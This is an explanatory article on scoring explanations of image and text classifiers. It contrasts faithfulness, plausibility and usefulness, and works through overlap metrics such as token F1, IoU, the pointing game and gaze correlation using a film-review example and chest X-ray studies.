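# How explanations of image and text models are scored: overlap, faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

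## What does it mean to score an explanation?

Machine-learning models that classify images or text usually give an answer without a reason. For example, one network might return the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and another the probability that a film review is favourable. Each network computes its output using millions of learned numbers, and reading them would tell a person very little. Explanation methods are meant to supply the missing reason, either by marking the pixels or words that supposedly drove a particular output or by giving a reason in ordinary language. Research on these methods is called explainable AI.

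Telling good explanations from bad ones has become its own research subject. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

Errors in explanations have practical consequences. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who traces a wrong prediction to a spurious feature. If the explanation is wrong, the clinician trusts the diagnosis on false grounds and the developer repairs something that was working. US law also requires creditors to tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing a loan, so a lender whose model is opaque needs some way to extract them.

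*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of the held-out messages right. An explanation of one prediction pointed to words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. The explanation had revealed a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the real reason for it.

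### Three forms of explanation

Suppose a sentiment model gives the ten-word film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout" a score of 0.90 for positive sentiment. An explanation of that score can take several forms.

An attribution map gives each word a number for how much it contributed to the output, so here it would be a list of ten numbers. For images, the numbers belong to pixels or regions and usually appear as a colour overlay, which most papers call a saliency map or heatmap.

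A rationale is a coarser explanation, a set of selected words or image regions with no numbers attached. Both people and methods can produce rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven text datasets, including film reviews, in which human annotators had marked the passages that support the correct answer. An attribution map becomes a rationale once someone chooses a rule for which features to keep. The most common rule, as Shanklin and colleagues note, is to keep the *k* highest-scoring features. With *k* set to three, the ten numbers are reduced to three words, and their relative weights are lost.

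The remaining form of explanation is a written reason, such as "the reviewer admires the acting". It is the easiest form to read, and it can include information that isn't in the input.

An explanation's form limits what it can express. Separate scores for each word cannot show that two words mattered only in combination, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also studies variants that score pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image.

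### How the methods work

The simplest attribution maps for images come from gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked pixels by the derivative of the class score, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a very small change in each pixel. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the derivative for every pixel at once.

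Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) in *Grad-CAM*, weights each feature map in the last of these layers by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. It then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a blurry heatmap for one class, only 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks they used.

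LIME, the method behind the "Posting" discovery, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, with random words missing or random patches greyed out, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores for the words or patches.

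SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the input features as the players in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the expected output. Since that change depends on which features came before, SHAP averages it over all possible orderings to get each feature's score. The scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction being explained.

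Attention weights need no separate calculation, because they are already part of many text models. An attention layer gives each word's internal representation a weight before combining them, and the explanation consists of those weights. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that they could often substitute very different weights and leave the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the trained network that computes them, and that the existence of another possible explanation does not refute the one in use. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

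Explanations in words come from a language model, often the same one that gives the answer. Sun distinguishes systems that answer first and explain afterwards, systems that write the explanation first and base the answer on it, and systems trained to produce both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before its answer, also counts as an explanation, though its original purpose was to improve accuracy. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that the model has no access to the internal process that produced its answer when it writes the reason, and that asking for a reason may change the answer.

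These methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the features identically. Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite that result in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method builds in its own assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. That seems right mathematically, but it does not help a clinician or developer who has several conflicting heatmaps and needs to act on one.

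### Why there is no answer key

A classifier's accuracy is easy to compute because each test image comes with its correct label. Explanations normally have no such label, because writing one would require knowing how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is true to the model, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Hiring annotators to write correct explanations does not solve the problem, because they know why a review is positive but not why the model scored it 0.90.

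Looking at an explanation is no substitute for scoring it, although it is common practice. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with heatmaps for a picture that a model has classified as a bird. If the heatmap highlights an odd area, the model may be using the wrong part of the picture and the heatmap may show this accurately, or the model may be sound and the heatmap wrong. A sensible-looking heatmap is ambiguous too, because a flawed explanation of a flawed model can also look sensible.

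Readability also limits how correct an explanation can be. Lundberg and Lee observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one can't be, because people can't follow it. Any readable explanation of a complex model is therefore an approximation, and on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think it unproductive to keep proving by counterexample that particular methods are not perfectly faithful. They ask for graded measures of how faithful a method is for given models and kinds of input.

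Every metric therefore measures a proxy, something observable that researchers hope rises and falls with the quality they care about. Some metrics measure the overlap between the explanation and the words a person marked. Others delete the highlighted words and record how far the model's score drops, while user studies measure how well people do a task with the explanation in front of them. Sun notes that the proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can change with the task and the model. Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer only in special cases, when they have built a model or dataset with the answer planted in it.

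### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Much of the confusion about scores arises because people don't settle what is being scored. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did on a given input. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to people or how well it matches what they marked. Jacovi and Goldberg drew the current distinction between the two, building on earlier definitions, and complained that many papers conflated them or never specified which they were testing. Usefulness is an explanation's measured effect on how well a person performs a task. Terms vary, and "fidelity" often means faithfulness, "persuasiveness" can mean plausibility, and "utility" is close to usefulness.

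An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will produce text that people find reasonable, but that training does not tie the text to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than one that looks broken. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to the reasoning that models write about images.

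Plausible explanations can make users perform worse. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found a language model's reasons persuasive even though its answer was wrong, which makes errors harder to catch.

The reverse case, an explanation that is faithful but implausible, arises whenever a model relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then called an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy or light. An explanation that highlights snow describes this classifier well, although nobody would mark snow as the sign of a wolf. Such explanations also seemed useful. Of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature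 rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change.

A faithful explanation is not always useful, however. A printout of every number in a network would be perfectly accurate but would help almost nobody. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation may be too technical, or too remote from the user's task, to support a decision.

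An unfaithful explanation could help people, though this is harder to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg show how with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue the opposite, that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the imaginary highlights help as a disguised signal of whether to accept an answer, and only while that signal is reliable. They would badly mislead a developer who used them to find out what was wrong with the model.

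Some experimental evidence, though from a controlled setting, also counts against inferring one property from another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained image models on data with planted shortcuts, using several training schemes meant to make the models rely on the right evidence. Two of the schemes improved plausibility more consistently than a perturbation-based measure of faithfulness. Another could make models more robust when the shortcut changed while lowering their faithfulness score.

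### Three explanations of one review

The invented film review brings these distinctions together. Suppose that a person, asked which words make the review positive, marks "the acting is superb". The model's 0.90 has a different source. In its training data the word "throughout" happened to occur mostly in favourable reviews, and the model relies on that shortcut here. Three methods now each offer a rationale for the 0.90:

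- Explanation A marks "thin", "acting" and "superb".
- Explanation B marks "the acting is superb", exactly the words the person chose.
- Explanation C marks only "throughout".

Most people shown the three explanations would probably pick B as the best. A looks like a slightly careless version of B, with one word of criticism mixed in, and C looks like a malfunction. But anyone who knows about the shortcut will prefer C as a description of the model, and a developer searching for shortcuts would learn most from it. A reader who only wants to find the praise in a long review might do better with B, though this would need to be measured.

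We know the shortcut here because the model is imaginary. An evaluator with a real model would have to decide which explanation deserves the highest score using only the review, the 0.90, the person's marks and the three sets of highlighted words.

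## How is an explanation compared with what people marked?

In the ten-word film review from the last section, the person marked four words, "the acting is superb". The most direct way to score explanations A, B and C is to count how many of those four words each one selects. These scores measure plausibility, and most need only three counts: the number of words the explanation selects (*s*), the number the person marked (*m*), and the number in both (*b*).

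Precision is *b*/*s*, the share of the selected words that the person also marked. Recall is *b*/*m*, the share of the person's words that the explanation found. Both measures come from information retrieval, where they describe the results of a document search. An explanation that selects the whole text has perfect recall, and one that selects a single safe word can have perfect precision, so researchers usually combine the two in their harmonic mean, F1:

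F1 = 2*b* / (*s* + *m*)

In text research this is token F1. A token is the unit a language model reads, either a word or a piece of one.

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared words by all the words that either side chose:

IoU = *b* / (*s* + *m* − *b*)

Intersection over union comes from computer vision, where researchers use it to compare the box a program predicts around an object with the box a person drew. DeYoung and colleagues applied it to text when they built the ERASER benchmark.

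Medical imaging often uses the Dice coefficient, which the ecologist Lee Dice proposed in 1945 to measure how often two species occur together. Its formula is 2*b* / (*s* + *m*), which is the same as F1. It also equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), which rises as IoU rises, so IoU and F1 rank explanations of any single input in the same order. Their averages over many inputs can still rank methods differently. For example, a method with an IoU of 0.5 on each of two reviews has a lower mean IoU than a method with 1 and 0.05, but a higher mean F1 (0.67 against 0.55).

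Explanation A selects "thin", "acting" and "superb", two of which the person marked. Its precision is 2/3, its recall 1/2, its F1 0.57 and its IoU 0.40. Explanation B scores 1 on all four measures, and Explanation C scores 0 on all four, although "throughout" is the word the model relied on.

### Spans, and three meanings of IoU-F1

People tend to mark phrases, but counting single words doesn't show whether an explanation found a phrase or only scattered parts of one. DeYoung and colleagues considered requiring phrases to match exactly but thought this too harsh, because one extra word breaks the match even though it usually doesn't change the meaning. For their IoU-F1 score, they count a selected span (a run of adjacent words) as a match if its IoU with some human span is more than 0.5. They compute precision, recall and F1 from these matches.

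No two of A's words are adjacent, so A consists of three one-word spans. "Thin" has an IoU of 0 with "the acting is superb", and "acting" and "superb" each have an IoU of 1/4. None passes 0.5, so A's IoU-F1 is 0, the same as C's.

Token F1 and IoU-F1 can also rank real systems differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that picks out words and classifies a film review from those words alone. When they trained it without human marks, it had a token F1 of 0.322 and an IoU-F1 of 0.012. Training on the marks lowered its token F1 to 0.285 and raised its IoU-F1 to 0.124, so it agreed better with people only when the comparison was by phrase rather than by word.

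Later papers have kept the name IoU-F1 but changed the calculation. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) drops the 0.5 cut-off. It averages each selected span's best IoU with any human span to get precision, and each human span's best IoU with any selected span to get recall. For A, precision is the mean of 0, 1/4 and 1/4, recall is 1/4, and F1 is 0.20.

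*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of hate-speech classifiers, defines IoU-F1 in its appendix as 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). As shown above, this formula gives token F1, which the appendix defines separately. But the main text describes IoU-F1 as using a threshold such as 50%, and one model scores 0.141 on IoU-F1 and 0.504 on token F1. A gap that large suggests that the experiments used the threshold and that the appendix formula is a mistake. Anyone who reimplemented the metric from the appendix would get much higher IoU-F1 scores than the paper reports.

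| Measure | A: thin, acting, superb | B: the acting is superb | C: throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 (Dice) | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU-F1, spans with a 0.5 cut-off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU-F1, average of best overlaps | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU-F1, as 2·IoU / (1 + IoU) | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |

Both span-based versions favour methods that select continuous text. On film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß compared Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same quantity as SHAP, with MaRC, which is designed to select longer runs of words. Their token F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.426 and 0.423, but the span score was 0.020 for Shapley value sampling and 0.118 for MaRC.

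### Turning scores into a selection

When the explanation starts as an attribution map, all these scores depend on how many words the evaluator keeps. Suppose A came from a map that gives "superb" 0.30, "acting" 0.22, "thin" 0.15, "throughout" 0.10, the second "the" 0.08, the second "is" 0.05, and the other four words 0.10 in total. Keeping the top three words gives A.

Keeping the top five words from the same map adds "throughout" and "the". Token F1 rises to 0.67 and IoU to 0.50, but the span-based IoU-F1 stays at 0 because the best span, "the acting", covers exactly half of the human phrase and the rule requires more than half. Keeping the top six words covers the whole phrase, which raises token F1 to 0.80 and IoU-F1 to 0.67.

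Researchers choose the cut in various ways. For their removal tests, DeYoung and colleagues kept as many words as people marked on average in the dataset. For one set of scores, Brinner and Zarrieß select as many words as people marked in each particular text. This makes precision and recall equal, but it also gives every method information it would not have in use. Their other set averages over 19 cuts, from the top 5% of words to the top 95%.

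The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require choosing a single cutoff. An evaluator goes down the ranked list of words, computes precision and recall at each step, and sums the precision values, each weighted by the increase in recall at that step. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, gives the formula as the sum of (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁)·*P*ₙ. Recall rises only when a step reaches a marked word, so only those steps add to the sum. In the map above, the marked words are in places 1, 2, 5 and 6, where precision is 1, 1, 3/5 and 4/6. Each raises recall by a quarter, so the AUPRC is 0.82.

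The score depends heavily on how much of the text people marked. Ranking the words of a long text at random gives a score roughly equal to the share of the text that was marked. DeYoung and colleagues found that random scores had an AUPRC of 0.014 on reports of clinical trials, which run to thousands of words, and 0.594 on short commonsense questions. Attention weights scored 0.506 on the trial reports and 0.606 on the questions, but the result on the questions is worse because it is hardly better than chance.

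### Boxes, outlines and heatmaps

In images, people usually mark an object by drawing a box around it or tracing its outline. Evaluators compute IoU and Dice with the same formulas as for text, but count pixels instead of words.

Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the hit rate as the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It needs neither a cut nor a box. They give the explanation method a category that is present in the photograph, such as "dog", and find the highest point of the resulting map. If the point lies on any dog that the annotators marked, it is a hit. They divide hits by hits plus misses for each category, then average the results across categories. Because some of the maps they compared were only seven cells across, they widened every marked region by 15 pixels.

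An explanation can easily point to the right place when the object is large and in the middle of the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs, and 27.7% on COCO, another standard collection with more categories and more crowded scenes. They therefore also scored a harder subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. On the Pascal photographs in this subset, always pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and their best method scored 72.3%.

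The hit rate uses only one point. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended version that counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss, which amounts to precision over the highlighted points. A related measure needs no threshold and divides the attribution inside the marked region by the attribution in the whole image. For the ten words above, this share is 0.65. The measure assumes positive scores, so evaluators usually set negative ones to zero.

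Some chest X-ray research also reports the intersection over the predicted box, which divides the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone. This too is a form of precision, so a tiny box anywhere inside a large lesion scores 1.

To turn a heatmap into a box, Zhang and colleagues kept the pixels above some multiple of the map's average value and drew the tightest box around them. They counted the box as correct if its IoU with the human box was at least 0.5. Drawing the tightest box makes the result sensitive to stray pixels. If a map perfectly highlights a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, plus one stray pixel that stretches the box to 20 by 20, the highlighted pixels have an IoU of 0.99 with the lesion, but the box has an IoU of 0.25 and fails.

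A method can do well in the pointing game and still get many boxes wrong. The best method in that game got 57.0% of the boxes wrong, while a simpler version of it got 38.7% wrong. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each method. The best threshold for the method that won the pointing game was zero, which keeps every pixel with a positive score, but even then its highlights were probably too small to fill the box.

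In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the findings to compare Grad-CAM with their own classifier, which scores small square patches separately and averages the results. The patch classifier's maps had a mean hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a conventional network and 0.814 for a radiologist. To compute IoU, they chose for each finding, such as an enlarged heart, the threshold that gave the highest mean IoU on a separate set of images.

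The IoU comparison depended on which images Wienholt and colleagues included. If the map highlights something in an X-ray without the finding, or nothing in an X-ray with it, the IoU is 0. When the average included those cases, one version of the patch maps had a mean IoU of 0.069 and Grad-CAM had 0.052. When it included only cases where both the map and the radiologists marked something, Grad-CAM had the higher mean, 0.227 to 0.168. They prefer the wider average because doctors most need reliable visual feedback when the model is wrong. That is a reasonable choice for a clinic, but the wider average mixes how accurate the highlighted area is with whether anything should have been highlighted.

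### What changes between pixels and words

A scoring formula made for images can behave quite differently on text. Moving the edge of an image region by one pixel changes little, because neighbouring pixels usually show almost the same thing. Adding or dropping one word can matter more, because neighbouring words can have unrelated meanings and there are far fewer words than pixels. In the film review, people marked four words, so each one missed lowers recall by 25 percentage points.

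The 0.5 cut-off accepts loosely drawn boxes, but it gives the shortest text rationales little of the tolerance that DeYoung and colleagues wanted. If a person marks a single word, a two-word span containing it has an IoU of exactly 0.5 and fails, so only an exact match counts. If a person marks two words, a span with one extra word passes, but a span with one word missing fails.

The score also depends on the unit counted. Many language models split rare words into several tokens, so a long unusual word may carry more weight in token F1 than a short common one. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, score whole sentences, so a long sentence counts no more than a short one. An ERASER benchmark pipeline that selects sentences had a token F1 of 0.145 on film reviews, where people had marked phrases. Its sentence-level F1, with the marks converted to sentences, was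 0.717. Some of the increase may come from other changes in how they handled the marks, but token F1 can count most of the words in a correctly chosen sentence as errors when the person marked only a phrase in it.

Lesions have the opposite difficulty, because their sizes vary so much. Shifting a 10-by-10-pixel box by three pixels both horizontally and vertically gives an IoU of 0.32 with the original box, while the same shift gives 0.89 for a 100-by-100 box. The same error on the film therefore counts as a failure for a small nodule but a success for an enlarged heart.

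Large findings, such as an enlarged heart, are also hard to compare. Wienholt and colleagues point out that radiologists naturally outline the whole heart, whereas attribution maps often highlight only the edges that help the model recognise the enlargement. Those edges may be all a model needs to judge width, but they cover little of the outlined area. For this finding, the radiologist's hit rate was 0.972 and Grad-CAM's was 0.376.

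### Whose marks?

Every agreement score depends on what someone decided to mark. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), one of the most widely used sources for text, contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three paid crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post, while the average post has 23.4 words. Posts labelled normal have no highlights.

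Few comparable collections exist. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level marks for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, and describes those for Hindi and Telugu as the first known.

The labels in HateXplain are disputable, and the marks depend on them. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, examined the 597 of 1,922 test posts on which their own classifier disagreed with the label. Two researchers with experience of hate speech judged the labelling problematic in 335 of them. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. The review covered only these disagreements, so it cannot give an error rate for the whole collection, but the 335 posts alone make up 17% of the test set. A hateful post labelled "normal" has no marked words, so an explanation that correctly finds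 the slur has no marked words to match.

Workers who agree on the label may still highlight different words. Muscato and colleagues report an average IoU between annotators of 0.35 on HateXplain, and 0.67 on a Portuguese collection that experts marked. An evaluator therefore has to merge the marks. Mathew and colleagues average them, so a word that two of three workers highlighted starts with a weight of 2/3. They then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Others keep the words that a majority highlighted, or every word that anyone highlighted.

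Scoring against the words a majority of annotators marked, rather than every word anyone marked, can change which model scores higher. Muscato and colleagues print a post attacking people who support refugees, on which three annotators highlighted six, eight and five words. Six words were highlighted by at least two annotators, and nine by at least one. One model selected exactly those six words, and another exactly those nine. Against the majority's six words, the first model has a token F1 of 1 and the second has 0.8. Against all nine words, the scores are reversed.

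Sometimes any one of several rationales is enough on its own. Glockner and colleagues give the example of the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the source says that she married four times, and another describes how her first three marriages and her last one ended. Either sentence verifies the claim, but if the evaluator combines them, a model that selects only one has a recall of 1/2. Glockner and colleagues therefore score each explanation against the most similar human rationale, and Palikhe and colleagues describe the same rule for token F1. The combined marks are the right target when people have marked all the evidence and the evaluator wants to know how much of it the explanation found.

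Disagreement between annotators also limits how high a method can be expected to score in practice. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found a token F1 of 0.80 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A method that scores 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions agrees with the majority about as well as a typical annotator does.

### When only the words have marks

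Marking images is expensive, and for some tasks the correct region is unclear. Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026) faced this problem in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, which sorts tweets from natural disasters into classes such as infrastructure damage or rescue effort. Each tweet has a text and a photograph. Three annotators marked the words that justified the class, but nobody marked the photographs.

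Their system uses the rationale for the text to find one for the photograph. It learns from the human marks which words to select, then scores each square patch of the photograph by how closely its internal representation matches those of the selected words. For the text "a bridge washed out by rains", patches that show the broken bridge should score highest. A second stage classifies the tweet from the selected words and patches, with the rest masked or blurred.

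Nguyen and colleagues' system scored a token F1 of 0.826 on the words, compared with 0.811 for an earlier text-only system and 0.552 for GPT-4, which they prompted with one example. They couldn't compute an IoU for the photographs because people had not marked regions in them. Instead, they kept the top 25% of patches, blacked out the rest, and asked people to name the class. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 62% when they saw the top 25% of pixels from an attribution method applied to a separate image classifier.

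The 74% shows that the visible patches contain enough for a person to guess the class, whether or not that person would have chosen the same patches. It is not an overlap score, and it measures something different from the 0.826. The comparison used only 20 images, which both systems had classified correctly, and it changed both the classifier and the explanation method. It gives some support to the idea that word marks can stand in for image marks, but a small set of photographs with human outlines would have tested this more directly.

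### Comparing heatmaps with where radiologists look

Eye tracking can collect human data without asking anyone to draw. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used recordings of five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays and dictated a report on each one. For each reading, they made a gaze map by placing a blurred spot wherever the radiologist's eyes rested, weighting it by how long the eyes stayed there, and adding the spots together.

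A gaze map has no sharp boundary, so they used two scores from research on predicting where people look. One is the pixel-by-pixel Pearson correlation between the gaze map and the attribution map. The other, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the attribution map has a higher value at a place where radiologists looked than at a place chosen at random, so 0.5 is chance. They estimated it from 1,000 places of each kind per image. Correlation falls if the attribution map highlights areas nobody looked at, while the AUC hardly changes if the map is too blurry.

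Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues estimated what a good score would be by comparing each radiologist with the average of the other four. The correlation was 0.632 and the AUC was 0.790. They also scored a plain outline of the lung area, which contains no information about disease. Its correlation was 0.637, as good as a radiologist's, and its AUC was 0.735. The best Grad-CAM map had a correlation of 0.437 and an AUC of 0.696. The lung outline scored higher than the explanation method on both measures because radiologists look at the lungs in every chest X-ray.

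Gaze researchers handle this with shuffled scores, which correct for where people usually look. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues aligned the lungs and hearts across all the X-rays, then averaged the gaze to get a typical gaze map. The shuffled correlation is the attribution map's correlation with the actual gaze minus its correlation with the typical gaze. The shuffled AUC draws its comparison points from the typical gaze map, so an attribution map scores well only if it highlights places that attracted more attention than usual in that X-ray.

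| Map compared with gaze | Correlation | AUC | Shuffled correlation | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.790 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Lung outline | 0.637 | 0.735 | −0.187 | about 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, standard network | 0.437 | 0.696 | −0.067 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention layers | 0.343 | 0.678 | 0.029 | 0.529 |

After the correction, the lung outline ranks last and the two Grad-CAM maps swap ranks. The better one matches the radiologists on shuffled correlation (0.029 against 0.028), and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that attribution maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. The results support only a weaker claim, because both values are barely above zero, the map was the best of eight they tried, and the radiologists still scored clearly higher on shuffled AUC.

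Gaze is also an indirect record of evidence, since radiologists have to look at healthy areas to rule out abnormalities. The Grad-CAM maps that agreed best with gaze combined the maps for all 14 possible labels with equal weight, including labels for diseases the patient did not have. Agreement was higher on the 74 X-rays in which most of the radiologists had reported an abnormality, with a shuffled correlation of 0.048 between radiologists and 0.045 for Grad-CAM. On the 17 normal X-rays, both values were slightly negative, perhaps because nothing in a healthy chest stands out.

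## What does agreement with human marks show?

Features that usually appear in the same place can inflate scores for boxes and outlines, just as they do for gaze. The heart is always in roughly the same place, for example, so a box drawn there will overlap the radiologist's mark for an enlarged heart regardless of what the model relied on.

CheXlocalize, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022, is a standard dataset for comparing attribution maps with radiologists. Wienholt and colleagues describe it as having 234 chest X-rays for tuning and 668 for testing, with pixel-level outlines for ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of three outlined the test images again. Saporta and colleagues used the second set of outlines as a human benchmark, and the attribution maps fell short of it. This comparison did not show how much of either score came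 from the typical location of each finding, which Qiu (2026) measured separately in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*.

### Keeping the box but moving it

Qiu worked mainly with ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A program had extracted the disease labels from written reports, and radiologists had drawn 984 boxes on 880 of the images to mark eight types of finding. Qiu trained three kinds of classifier (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) three times each on the labels alone, then turned their attribution maps into boxes.

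The maps included Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM weights the last feature maps by the classifier's learned weights for the finding, while Grad-CAM weights them by gradients. Qiu also designed a map called PACE, which multiplies the CAM map by a second map that shows how unusual each patch looks compared with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays. A separate network, trained without disease labels, produces the second map.

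Qiu compared each predicted box with three position controls of the same size: a shifted copy, a randomly placed box and a box at the centre of the image. For each finding, Qiu kept the control that did best. A box counted as a success if its overlap with the radiologist's box reached 0.1, a lenient standard. The final score is the average success rate across the eight findings.

Qiu compared CAM on DenseNet-121 with controls, the strongest of which used boxes with CAM's sizes but not its positions. When overlap was the intersection divided by the area of the predicted box, CAM scored 0.490 and this control scored 0.392, or 80% as much. With IoU, the scores were 0.484 and 0.371, so the control scored 77% as much.

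| Map, on DenseNet-121 | Score, intersection over predicted box | Strongest control | Findings won | Score, IoU | Strongest control | Findings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.490 | 0.392 | 2 of 7 | 0.484 | 0.371 | 2 of 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.547 | 0.406 | 3 of 7 | 0.533 | 0.363 | 4 of 7 |
| PACE | 0.610 | 0.380 | 5 of 7 | 0.598 | 0.325 | 6 of 7 |

The table counts wins out of seven findings because it excludes cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), which a fixed box can locate. CAM's control found every case, so success on this finding is no evidence that the map located anything. Excluding cardiomegaly lowers CAM's score from 0.490 to 0.417. A map wins on a finding if it beats its control by a statistically significant margin in all three training runs. CAM and Grad-CAM won on two to four findings with every classifier.

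These counts are probably too low, because Qiu chose the strongest control on the same boxes used for the test, which makes the control harder to beat. A map that fails to beat it may therefore still carry information about position, and so may a map with a low score. Grad-CAM found only 13% of nodules, but in each training run it found 7 to 10 that the control missed and missed none that the control found. These few successes are better evidence that a map carries information about position than CAM's perfect record on hearts is.

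The result also held on CheXlocalize, where Qiu converted the outlines into 2,744 boxes. CAM scored 0.653, compared with 0.606 for its control. Grad-CAM scored 0.598, below its control at 0.606.

Qiu also tested the radiologists, because a control that nobody could beat would only show that the task was too hard. The test used boxes around one group's outlines as predictions and boxes around the other group's outlines as the answers. The radiologists beat their control on four to seven of the seven or eight informative findings, depending on the set-up, while CAM and Grad-CAM did so on two or three in the same collection.

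The radiologists' count varied so much partly because the two groups drew outlines of different sizes. The outlines by the group of three had a median area 68% of the reference. The radiologists beat the control by IoU on seven of eight findings when those smaller outlines were the predictions, but on four when the roles were reversed. A small box has a small control, which rarely overlaps a marked area by chance. The comparison also slightly overstates the radiologists' performance, because it leaves out 37 cases in which only the reference group marked the finding.

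### Threshold, box rule and box size

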